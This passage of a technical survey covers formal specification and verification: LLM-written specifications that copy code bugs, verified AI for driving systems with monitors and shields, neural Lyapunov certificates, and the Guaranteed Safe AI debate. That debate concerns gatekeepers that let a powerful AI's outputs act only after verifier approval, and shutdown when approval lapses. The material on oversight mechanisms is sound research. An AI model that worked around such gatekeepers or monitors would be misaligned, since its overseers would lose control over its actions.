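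To measure how often models avoid such errors, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues turned specifications into executable checks and ran them on test cases for 581 programming-contest problems. The tests included inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed all tests for 77.8% of the problems. The rates were 51.1% to 57.8% for other leading models and 21.5% to 25.5% for open-source models. These results date from May 2026, so newer models may do better. A language model used as a judge missed 26% of the failures the tests found.

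A contract can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 13,716 generated files, each with a program, its contract and a proof. They applied three checks to the files the verifier accepted. The first looks for *vacuous* contracts, which accept no inputs or permit every output. The second uses test cases, and the third tries to prove the contract equivalent to a reference contract.

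Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. The tests rejected 23.6%, and of the files that passed the tests, 63.2% had a contract that the verifier could prove equivalent to the reference. One contract, for a program that finds the shortest list in a collection, required the output to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. If the collection contained [1, 2] and [3], the correct output would be [3], but the contract would also accept [9].

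The 42.3% figure may underestimate the share of good contracts, because a failed proof doesn't establish that a generated contract differs from its reference, and the reference itself can be wrong. Wang, Jiang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious references out of 762 and found likely defects in 36. When they repaired one of these references, 10 of the 11 generated files that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

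*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes another test for permissive specifications. A language model judges whether a specification accepts a known wrong output. If its answer is yes, the model tries to prove it. The test doesn't check a "no" answer, so some permissive specifications may pass.

### When the specification contains the bug

The main objection to learned specifications is that they can turn a bug into a requirement. The transmission model was supposed to stay below 120 mph, but the mined requirement allows 155. A proof that the model never exceeds 155 mph would be valid, but it would certify behaviour that the original requirement prohibits. Because mining searches for statements that are true of the existing system, checking that system against them provides little evidence that it is correct.

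Mined requirements are more useful for checking later versions, but an improved version can violate them. For example, a car that reached 100 mph in 11 seconds would violate the mined minimum of 12.2 seconds.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often language models make this mistake. They gave three models the English requirements and code for 903 incorrect C programs, without mentioning that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail. They classified the results by running the specifications on test cases:

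| Specification | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: matches the requirement and exposes the bug | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong: fails verification but doesn't match the requirement | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled: passes because it follows the bug | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak: passes because it asks too little | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

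Only about a quarter of the specifications were correct. Among those that let an incorrect program pass, specifications that reproduced the bug outnumbered those that were too weak. The models ran without extended reasoning, and the automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgments, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

The verifier's approval was still some evidence that a program was correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 25.2% of a separate set of correct programs and 3.7% of the incorrect ones. If half of all programs were incorrect, about one in eight accepted programs would have a bug. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, more than one in three would.

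One reply to the objection is to check the specification against an independent source, such as tests with known answers. This can expose a copied bug, but only in cases the tests cover and if the tests don't share the error. *VerusEval*'s test cases got their labels from the reference programs and contracts, so a faulty reference can make both the tests and the comparison wrong.

Separating the requirement from the code within a single model helped less. Wang, Chen and colleagues had the models work out the expected behaviour from the English text before they saw the code. The number of correct specifications rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Several rounds of feedback from the verifier raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5's total fell from 256 to 251. Feedback from a failed proof can lead a model to change a correct specification until it fits the faulty code.

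Human review can catch errors that no automatic check recognizes. Designers found the diesel engine's bug because they knew the pressure should settle. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* treats mined specifications as "de facto" descriptions that an engineer then refines into requirements.

Reviewers may be able to check a specification without reading formulas. As in component-based synthesis, a solver could search for a case on which two candidate specifications disagree, and a person could then give the correct answer for that case. For example, most people could tell that [9] is not the shortest list in a collection that doesn't contain it. But this method reveals only differences between the candidates, so it misses any bug they all share. For a complex controller, the reviewer may also not know the right answer.

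The safest option is to use learned statements *only as proof aids*. A learned invariant for the loop above can help prove that $x$ is never 7 at the end, but the statement proved is still the original assertion. A wrong invariant can make the proof fail but can't make a false assertion provable. This fully answers the objection for invariants, provided the assertion comes from someone who knows what the program should do. It doesn't help when the assertion is missing, which is the usual reason for mining requirements.

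## The argument for applying synthesis to machine-learned components

Many systems now contain components that nobody wrote line by line. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking may use a neural network to find obstacles in camera images. A neural network is a function with millions of numerical parameters set by training. *Verified AI* is the goal of building such systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version 2016) proposes formal inductive synthesis as a way to build the learned components.

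They start from what a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. Learned components make all three hard to supply. Seshia and colleagues divide the difficulty into five challenges and propose a principle for each:

| Challenge | Difficulty | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every relevant feature of rush-hour traffic | Find the assumptions the system depends on, monitor them, and gather data to improve the model |
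| Specification | No formula defines a pedestrian | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, and use numerical measures as well as yes-or-no properties |
| Modelling components that learn | Networks have huge numbers of parameters and may change in use | Analyse simpler abstractions of them, and have them explain their outputs |
| Computational engines | There are far too many inputs and states to search | Develop randomized and quantitative methods for testing and verification |
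| Correctness by construction | A full solution requires solving the other four | Use formal inductive synthesis, together with checks at run time |

### The argument and its premises

In the notation of counterexample-guided synthesis, the task is to find a network $f$ such that

$$\exists f \;\, \forall e \;\, \sigma(S[f], e),$$

where $S[f]$ is the car with the network $f$ installed, $e$ is anything the environment might do, and $\sigma$ is true if the car behaves correctly. Seshia and colleagues make their case in a few sentences. Written out, it has five premises:

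1. Training a network is a search through a concept class.
2. Designers can specify the behaviour that matters.
3. An oracle can detect violations of the specification.
4. The model of the environment is adequate.
5. Counterexamples lead the learner to a correct network.

If all five hold and the oracle is a sound verifier, the finished system is correct in the real environment as well as in the model.

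Training fits the definition of a search, but the earlier theory is less useful here because the class of candidate networks is so large. A network with 60 million 32-bit parameters has $2^{1{,}920{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so a bound of one verifier call per candidate is meaningless in practice. The class may also contain no correct network, and the designer usually can't find this out in advance. But as with programs written by language models, a candidate that passes a sound verifier meets the specification, however the learner found it.

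### Specifying the whole system

Perception is the most obvious obstacle to writing a specification. To prove that a network recognizes pedestrians in colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a verifier would need a formula that determines which of the $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible images contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write such a formula. Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest that the designer specify what the whole car must do. For example, it must keep a minimum distance from any object while the car is moving, a requirement that doesn't mention images or networks.

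It can still limit the errors the network may make. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 8 m/s², and must stop at least 5 metres away. Its stopping distance is $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres, so it has to start braking by the time it is 30 metres away. If the network processes ten images a second, starting at 50 metres, it gets 11 images in time. It only has to detect the obstacle in one of them, provided the car then brakes at once and keeps braking. It doesn't have to classify the obstacle correctly as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

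For physical safety, this answers much of the objection. But a network that always reports an obstacle meets the requirement by keeping the car stationary, so the designer must also require the car to make progress. The requirement also concerns the true distance, which can be read from a simulator but only estimated on the road. Seshia and colleagues therefore include in the requirement's definition the sensors used to check it. For testing the network by itself, they consider an approximate specification good enough, such as one that a tool mines from the network's behaviour.

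### Searching for failures with Scenic and VerifAI

Even with a precise specification, checking a system that combines discrete steps with continuous motion is undecidable in general, even if the motion follows linear rules. Seshia and colleagues therefore often use a falsifier as the oracle. In this case, the falsifier searches for a run in which the gap between the car and an obstacle falls below the required minimum. But Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) that falsification is good at finding bugs but offers no guarantee when it finds none.

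Seshia's group built two open-source tools that search through descriptions of scenes instead of pixels. Searching pixel by pixel would be infeasible, and most random pixel changes don't correspond to anything that happens on a road. *Scenic* is a programming language for describing random scenes, such as a badly parked car whose position and angle vary. *VerifAI* takes a Scenic program, a system and a requirement. It generates a scene, runs the system in a simulator, measures how close the run came to violating the requirement, and uses the result to choose the next scene. It can also analyse the failures and supply new training data.

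*Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that must go around a broken-down car. It should start to change lanes when the distance falls below 15. VerifAI found a failure in which the network estimated the distance as 14.5 when it was actually 30, which would trigger the lane change much too early. The designer can retrain the network or redesign the controller to tolerate such errors.

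Seshia also reports a test of whether simulation results carry over to a real car. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running the self-driving software Apollo 3.5, had to turn right while a pedestrian was crossing. VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and about 2% violated the safety requirement. The researchers repeated seven of the simulated cases, some safe and some unsafe, on a test track with a robotic dummy.

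Cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track 62.5% of the time, and one led to a collision. Cases that were safe in simulation were safe on the track 93.5% of the time. The remaining 6.5% matter most for a guarantee, because they are failures that the simulation did not predict. The software had lost track of the pedestrian several times. These percentages are rough because they come from only seven cases in one scenario.

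A search that finds no violations can support at most a statistical claim. If 1,294 independent random simulations had produced no violation, the failure rate would be below about 0.23% with 95% confidence, but only for scenes from the same Scenic program run in the simulator. A directed search doesn't justify even this claim, because its runs are not a random sample.

### Modelling the environment

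If a cautious designer let the other cars in the model do anything physically possible, the verifier would reject every controller in dense traffic, because some combination of the cars' movements always causes a crash. A narrower model gives more useful results but may leave out something that really happens.

Seshia notes that modelling even a fairly simple microcontroller by hand can take several months. One solution is to learn the model from measurements, as GameTime does for a processor. For one program, GameTime measured nine of the 256 paths and predicted the running times of all of them.

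Nine measurements can be enough to predict the running time of all $2^8 = 256$ paths through a program with eight two-way branches in a row. Suppose each branch adds a fixed time when the program takes it, regardless of what happens at the other branches. Then only nine numbers are unknown, a base time and eight additions. One measurement with no branches taken and one with each branch taken alone determine all nine, and a solver can find the inputs that lead the program down these paths.

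The structure hypothesis is that times add up in this way, apart from disturbances whose average stays within a limit. Suppose the base time is 100 cycles and two of the branches add 20 each, but when the program takes both, they push each other's data out of the processor's fast memory, which adds another 15. The model predicts 140 cycles for that path, but the true time is 155. The nine measurements don't show this extra time, because none of them includes both branches. If the deadline is 150 cycles, the model would wrongly predict that the program meets it.

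### Monitors, backups and shields

Nobody can list in advance every condition that matters on an open road. Seshia and colleagues propose that the design tools work out which assumptions about the environment are sufficient for the safety proof, and that the car check these assumptions as it drives. The assumptions should be as weak as possible, but the car's sensors must be able to check them. By 2017, researchers had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

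If an assumption fails, something safe has to take over. The *Simplex* architecture combines an unverified complex controller, a simple backup controller with a safety proof, and a monitor that switches between them. In the braking example, suppose the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, at which speed it needs 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at about 32.8 metres to preserve the 5-metre gap. The car then stops in time whatever the complex controller does. Seshia's group built SOTER, a framework for designing such systems.

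A *shield* is similar, but it blocks individual unsafe actions instead of handing control to a backup. In both designs, the proof depends on the other assumptions but not on the complex controller. On ice, for example, the brakes might provide only 2 m/s² of deceleration, which increases the stopping distance from 25 metres to 100, so a monitor that switches at 32.8 metres would switch far too late.

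The monitor also needs a measurement of the distance. If this comes from the same network that the complex controller uses, both will miss any obstacle the network misses. An independent sensor such as radar makes this less likely, but the proof then depends on the radar. There must also be a safe action to switch to, and while a car can usually brake, an aircraft in flight can't simply stop.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that shields and learned certificates still rest on strong assumptions. Depending on the method, they need an accurate model of the safety-relevant part of the environment, need fully known dynamics, or fail to scale to large domains. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot finds a promising shortcut that it rarely visited in training. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the training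 data did not include the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier track the model's reliability in each area and mark such a route as uncertified. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that extending the existing theory to general settings is difficult.

### Retraining on counterexamples

In *counterexample-guided data augmentation*, the designer takes the images on which the system failed, adds them to the training set, and retrains the network. Seshia describes a project with Boeing on a research system that steers an aircraft as it taxis. The researchers used Scenic and VerifAI to find failures, then retrained the network to eliminate them.

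Retraining a network on counterexamples resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, but the proof that the synthesis loop terminates doesn't apply. That proof requires each new candidate to be correct on every earlier counterexample, while ordinary training minimizes average error. If a designer adds ten counterexamples to 100,000 images, they make up about 0.01% of the training set, so the network can get all ten wrong and still have a very low average error. Retraining can also correct those ten failures but cause mistakes on images the network previously got right.

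A toy detector shows how the loop can run forever. The detector reports an obstacle whenever the contrast in an image exceeds a threshold. A pedestrian in dark clothes has contrast 2, and a harmless shadow has contrast 4:

| Threshold | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| 3 | misses the pedestrian |
| 1 | brakes for the shadow |
| 5 | misses the pedestrian |
| 1 | brakes for the shadow |

No threshold works for both images. A learner required to fit every example would report failure after two counterexamples, but one that only minimizes the number of errors, and breaks ties in favor of the newest image, switches between 1 and 5 forever.

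One reply is that the synthesis loop doesn't have to converge for its results to be safe. If the designer accepts a network only after a sound verifier has approved it, the worst outcome is having no network to use. A falsifier alone doesn't provide this protection. For small neural controllers, the learner can sometimes supply a certificate that makes sound verification possible.

Seshia and colleagues expect correct-by-construction synthesis to be "difficult, if not impossible" in many cases, including autonomous driving, because verification is usually undecidable and environments are hard to model. For driving, they recommend combining verification during design with monitoring and recovery on the road.

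This is a major concession, since driving is the main example. The original argument can still work for a component that a verifier can handle in an environment that engineers understand well. For a self-driving car, synthesis can improve the network, but any guarantee has to come from the monitor and the backup.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply a similar approach to much more capable AI systems. They propose three parts: a *world model* that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that checks the outputs against both. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose environment they describe in Scenic.

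The AI proposes an action or a controller, and a *gatekeeper* lets the proposal take effect only if the verifier approves it. In synthesis terms, the AI is the learner, so nobody has to prove anything about its network. But the world model now has to cover every way a proposal could cause the kinds of harm the specification rules out. This is a much larger task for a national power grid than for a car approaching a stationary obstacle.

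Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on *threat modelling*, which means working out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is also very sceptical that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. The guarantee covered the design of its onboard software but not the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

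*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. Suppose a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45, and a proof that uses only the limit of 50 holds in either case. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation* if it includes everything that can happen, even if it also includes things that can't.

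According to the same reply, there are options between complete certainty and mere estimates. Some proofs establish that an event never happens in the model, and others establish an upper limit on its probability, such as 1%. A weaker kind shows that an estimate will approach a correct limit as the computation continues, though it may still be wrong when the computation stops.

Dickson also expects that any guarantees will cover only short periods. The co-author responds that short periods can be enough if the AI needs new approval before each one ends, and otherwise shuts down or switches to a safe mode. In *black-box Simplex*, the verifier only has to prove that, a couple of steps from now, the backup could still bring the system to safety, not that the AI's controller is safe indefinitely.

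These replies show that the proposal is coherent, but someone still has to establish that the over-approximation is sound. In the braking example, a model that assumes braking of at least 8 m/s² lets the car allow 25 metres to stop, but the assumption is false on ice. Assuming a minimum of 2 m/s² would be true on more roads, but a car that always allowed 100 metres to stop would be of little use in a city. Wider margins also don't help with something the model leaves out, such as a child who runs into the road.

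The co-author gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that imitated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot learned well enough to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. The co-author suggests that a monitor could compare the simulation with reality and switch to a backup when they diverge, which works only if the difference appears early enough to recover.

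The co-author also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit world model at least lets other people inspect them. This is a good reason to build such models but a weaker reason to call the result guaranteed, since inspectors can miss the same things the designers missed.

In the comments on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of formal methods accepts most of his specific points but draws different conclusions. This is partly because the supporter expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

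### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme set out to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

The programme soon cancelled its search for a team to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper system, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, ARIA, 2025). In the updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's current director, Ammann, reports moving the £18 million for this work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers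 less likely than before, and has made society's resilience to AI risks the new focus.

The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, with a trusted checker verifying the proofs. One planned type of specification limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann expects people to focus on reviewing the specifications and assumptions, because the proof checker can't check whether these are right.

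The first applications are in cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

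Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Critics mostly accept that proofs work for software, so a verified firewall would show that AI can make such proofs faster and cheaper, but it would provide little evidence on the hardest part of the dispute, which is whether a world model can support guarantees for a power grid or a medical device. Ammann hopes to extend the work to such systems but says how quickly that can happen is an open question. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

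## Neural controllers with learned proofs

A *neural controller* is a neural network that reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs a command to its motors. Its inputs are usually a few measured quantities rather than millions of pixels, so a designer can write both the requirement and a model of the machine as formulas. A synthesis algorithm can then search for a *certificate*, a function whose properties prove that the controlled machine behaves as required.

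### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Suppose the state $s$ of a system changes at the rate $s' = f(s)$, where $f$ already includes the controller. Suppose also that $f(0) = 0$, so the system stays at 0 once it is there. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ gives every state a number, much like an energy, and meets three conditions in a region $D$ around 0:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(s) > 0 \;\text{ for } s \neq 0, \qquad \dot V(s) = \nabla V(s) \cdot f(s) < 0 \;\text{ for } s \neq 0.$$

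The gradient $\nabla V$ contains the slope of $V$ in each direction, so $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system is *asymptotically stable*: when it starts close enough to 0, it stays close and converges to 0. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) explains that any starting point in a set of the form $V(s) \le \beta$ is close enough if the set lies wholly inside $D$. Such a set is a *region of attraction*, because the system could leave it only if $V$ increased.

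A *barrier certificate* proves safety instead. The designer specifies the possible initial states and the unsafe states. In a common version, the function $B$ must satisfy

$$B \le 0 \;\text{ on initial states}, \qquad B > 0 \;\text{ on unsafe states}, \qquad \dot B < 0 \;\text{ wherever } B = 0.$$

The system could reach an unsafe state only by crossing $B = 0$ while $B$ was rising, which the third condition forbids. A barrier certificate doesn't show that the system ever settles down.

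### A certificate from two counterexamples

Consider the system $x' = -x + 4y$, $y' = -y$. Here $y$ always shrinks, but a large $y$ pushes $x$ upwards, so from (1, 1) the value of $x$ rises to about 1.89 before it falls. Take as candidates the functions $V = x^2 + c\,y^2$ with $c > 0$. They all meet the first two conditions, so only the third is in doubt:

$$\dot V = 2x(-x + 4y) + 2cy(-y) = -2x^2 + 8xy - 2c\,y^2.$$

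The learner chooses a $c$ that makes $\dot V$ negative at the states sampled so far, and the verifier searches the whole plane for a state where it isn't:

| Candidate | Counterexample | $\dot V$ at that state | Requirement on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | (1, 1) | 4 | $c > 3$ |
| $c = 3.5$ | (2, 1) | 1 | $c > 4$ |
| $c = 5$ | none | | |

To see that $c = 5$ is correct, rewrite the derivative as

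$$\dot V = -2(x - 2y)^2 - 2(c - 4)\,y^2.$$

This is negative everywhere except at 0 if and only if $c$ is greater than 4.

The loop might never have ended, because $c$ can take infinitely many values and so the earlier termination argument doesn't apply. A counterexample $(x, 1)$ requires $c > 4x - x^2$, a bound below 4 unless $x = 2$. If the learner always chose a value barely above the latest bound, and the verifier never returned a state with $x = 2y$, the candidates could keep approaching 4 without reaching it.

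The same function also gives a safety proof. Let the initial states be the square where $x$ and $y$ lie between −1 and 1, let the unsafe states be those with $x \ge 3$, and let $B = x^2 + 5y^2 - 6$. Then $B$ is at most 0 on the square and at least 3 on the unsafe states, and wherever $B$ equals 0, it decreases as the system moves. So the system can't reach an unsafe state from the square.

### Replacing the template by a network

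The function $x^2 + 5y^2$ is a tiny neural network in which two neurons square their inputs and the output adds the results with weights 1 and 5. A larger network can represent many more functions, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right template.

The learner then uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss. Chang and colleagues sample states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and minimize

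$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl(\max(0, -V(s_i)) + \max(0, \dot V(s_i))\Bigr) + V(0)^2.$$

The same gradient descent also adjusts the controller, so the learner can change the system as well as the certificate. The constant function $V = 0$ has zero loss everywhere but is not a Lyapunov function, so a candidate can have zero loss and still violate the Lyapunov conditions at the samples. As with retraining on images, a new candidate can fail on an old counterexample.

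The verifier's task changes more. The formula now contains many nested nonlinear functions, so completing the square, which was enough for $c = 5$, no longer works. Chang and colleagues give the formula to dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic that works with a tolerance $\delta$. If dReal reports that no violation exists, it is right. Otherwise it returns a state that violates the conditions or comes within $\delta$ of violating them, so the report may be a false alarm. The tolerance can therefore make the loop reject a good certificate but not accept a bad one.

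False alarms are hard to avoid near 0, where $\dot V$ approaches zero. In the example with $c = 5$, $\dot V$ at (0.01, 0.005) is −0.00005, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a tolerance of 0.0001. The usual solution is to exclude a small ball around 0 from the check.

### From pendulums to quadrotors

Chang and colleagues learned controllers and certificates for systems with two to six state variables. For an inverted pendulum, the solver confirmed the certificate's conditions up to a distance of 6 from the upright position. An older polynomial method gave an elliptical region with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. The learner took at least 13 times as long as the solver on all four systems they timed.

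Two of the harder results, for a ducted fan and a jointed robot, hold only for slightly relaxed conditions, which Chang and colleagues used to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The excluded ball also matters for the two-link robot, because its radius was 0.1 and the whole verified region had a radius of only 0.5.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) later reported a third problem in an appendix to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They say the published code for the path-following vehicle forces the controller to output zero when the vehicle is exactly on its path. But the path is a circle, so the vehicle has to keep steering. The state 0 was therefore not an equilibrium, and the vehicle couldn't converge to it as claimed. dReal could miss this because it never checked the ball around 0.

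FOSSIL is a general tool for the same loop. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) extended it in *Fossil 2.0* to seven kinds of requirement, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe region. They tested it on 17 problems with two to eight state variables, running each ten times from different random starting weights. The certificates had at most 24 neurons, and the average time for a successful run ranged from 0.2 to 124 seconds across the problems. The slowest problem was a safety proof with eight variables, where seven of the ten runs succeeded and verification took about three quarters of the time. Because the loop may never terminate, Edwards and colleagues stop it after 25 rounds, or 100 for the most complex requirements.

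When the system and the certificate are both polynomials, FOSSIL doesn't need the excluded ball, because it can use the solver Z3, which handles polynomials exactly.

Li and colleagues replaced dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier built for neural networks. It calculates upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a whole box of inputs, and splits the box if the bounds are too loose. On systems with two variables it took three to four seconds, compared with between two minutes and 11 hours for dReal. The evidence became weaker as the number of variables grew:

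| System | State variables | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, vehicle and two others | 2 | Proof of convergence in 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Proof of convergence in 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Proof in 58 hours that it never leaves a certain set |
| Two other aircraft | 6 | A search that found no counterexample |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million simulated runs, all of which converged |

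In the last case, longer searches often still found counterexamples to the certificate. The controller may still work, since a system can converge even when a particular $V$ fails to prove it.

Li and colleagues also found that counterexamples helped only after they had trained the controller and certificate on simulated trajectories. When they used counterexamples from the beginning, no run on the cart or the planar quadrotor produced a working controller. On the cart, controllers trained only on simulated trajectories passed every simulation, but their certificates failed every formal check. Adding the counterexample stage raised the success rate from 0 to 100%.

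*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) makes a related criticism, that networks trained on counterexamples can be hard to verify even when they are correct. An alternative is *certified training*, which divides the region into boxes and trains the network until the verifier's bounds hold on each box. For a quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify.

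### Certificates made of flat pieces

Chang and colleagues avoided ReLU networks, whose neurons compute $\max(0, z)$, because the kink at zero leaves $V$ without a derivative there. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the kinks, which divide the space into flat-sided regions where $V$ is linear.

The earlier example shows why this helps. The function $V = |x| + 5|y|$ is a ReLU network with four neurons, and its regions are the four quadrants. Where $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the gradient is (1, 5), so

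$$\dot V = (-x + 4y) + 5(-y) = -x - y,$$

which is negative. Where $x$ is positive and $y$ negative, the gradient is (1, −5) and $\dot V = -x + 9y$, which is negative too. The other two quadrants follow by symmetry. In general, the verifier can check $V > 0$ just by testing the corners of each region. For $\dot V$ the gradient is constant, so the only nonlinear part left is the system itself.

Hyperlyve, the tool built on this idea, finds the regions in parallel and returns a counterexample from every region that fails. In an early round on the Lorenz system, a model with three variables, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds. Two competing verifiers stopped after the first. The tests below had a limit of one hour:

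| System | State variables | Neurons per layer | Regions | Hyperlyve (s) | FOSSIL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 8, 8 | 37 | 11 | 703 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 24, 24 | 10,868 | 43 | timeout |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | 3,010 | 3,194 | timeout |
| Epidemic in a network of 3 places | 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 85 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Epidemic in a network of 7 places | 7 | 8, 8, 8 | 131 | 13 | 642, in 4 of 5 runs |
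| Epidemic in a network of 10 places | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | 107 | 77 | timeout |

The robot arm has fewer than half as many variables as the largest epidemic but took over 40 times as long, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The arm's controller has four layers of 64 neurons, and its equations are much more complicated. Hyperlyve also had an easier task than Li and colleagues' method because it works only with controllers that are already trained.

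The number of regions limits the approach. For a controller with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, Hyperlyve took 16 minutes just to list 6.4 million regions. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking $V > 0$ for a ReLU network is *co-NP-complete*, so no known algorithm is fast on every such network.

Another of their theorems needs a correction. They state that if $V$ decreases strictly inside every region, nobody has to check the boundaries between regions. This fails in four dimensions. Let $g$ be the largest of $|s_1|, \dots, |s_4|$, and let $V = g + \max(0, g - 1)$, whose slope changes where $g = 1$. Near the state (0, 0, 0, 1), let the system follow

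$$s_1' = -s_2, \quad s_2' = s_1, \quad s_3' = s_3^2 + (s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 0.01)^2, \quad s_4' = -(s_4 - 1)^2,$$

and farther away let these equations change smoothly into $s' = -s$. Then $V$ decreases inside every region and 0 is the only equilibrium. But from (0.1, 0, 0, 1) the system circles forever on the boundary $s_4 = 1$, where $V$ stays constant.

The published proof assumes that such a cycle must have sharp corners, but a three-dimensional boundary can contain a smooth circle. This should not affect the tool, which would not certify this example because its numerical bounds cover each region and its boundary.

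### Random and unknown systems

When chance affects a system, $V$ may not fall at every step. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) surveys certificates for this case. Most are *supermartingales*, functions whose expected value never rises from one step to the next.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1, and at each step it either doubles or drops to 0 with equal probability. Its expected next value equals its current value, so $V(x) = x/64$ is a supermartingale. $V$ starts at 1/64 and reaches 1 when the quantity reaches 64. By a standard inequality, the probability of ever reaching 64 is therefore at most 1/64. In this example it is exactly 1/64, because the quantity has to double six times in a row.

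Abate describes the general method as a *neural proof* with two parts: a rule that lists the conditions a certificate must meet, and a network that meets them. These certificates can also prove that a probabilistic program terminates with probability one. Some researchers avoid the computation an SMT solver requires by using the training samples themselves to obtain a statistical guarantee. This scales better, but the result is only probably approximately correct.

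When a system's equations are unknown, the verifier has no formula to check. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) runs the usual loop with an SMT solver but takes all its information about the system from data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does something similar for stability. For the Lorenz system, it learned a controller and a Lyapunov function with 80 neurons each, and dReal confirmed the conditions on a cube from −1 to 1 in each direction, except for a ball of radius 0.1.

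The data needed can grow very quickly with the number of variables. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) approximates an unknown random system by a finite model instead of learning a neural certificate. With $n$ samples and $d$ variables, the error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+d)}$. Halving the error therefore takes $2^{3+d}$ times as much data, which is 32 times for two variables and 8,192 times for ten. The rate is asymptotic, so it doesn't by itself bound the error for a particular data set.

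### Replacing the network by a program

A designer can also train a network and then replace it with something simpler to verify. Suppose a controller can move a cart by any amount $u$ at each step, so that the next position is $x + u$, and a network has learned to halve the distance to 0. A *decision tree*, which chooses its output through a series of simple tests, might replace it with three rules:

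- If $x > 1$, move by −1.
- If $x < -1$, move by +1.
- Otherwise, don't move.

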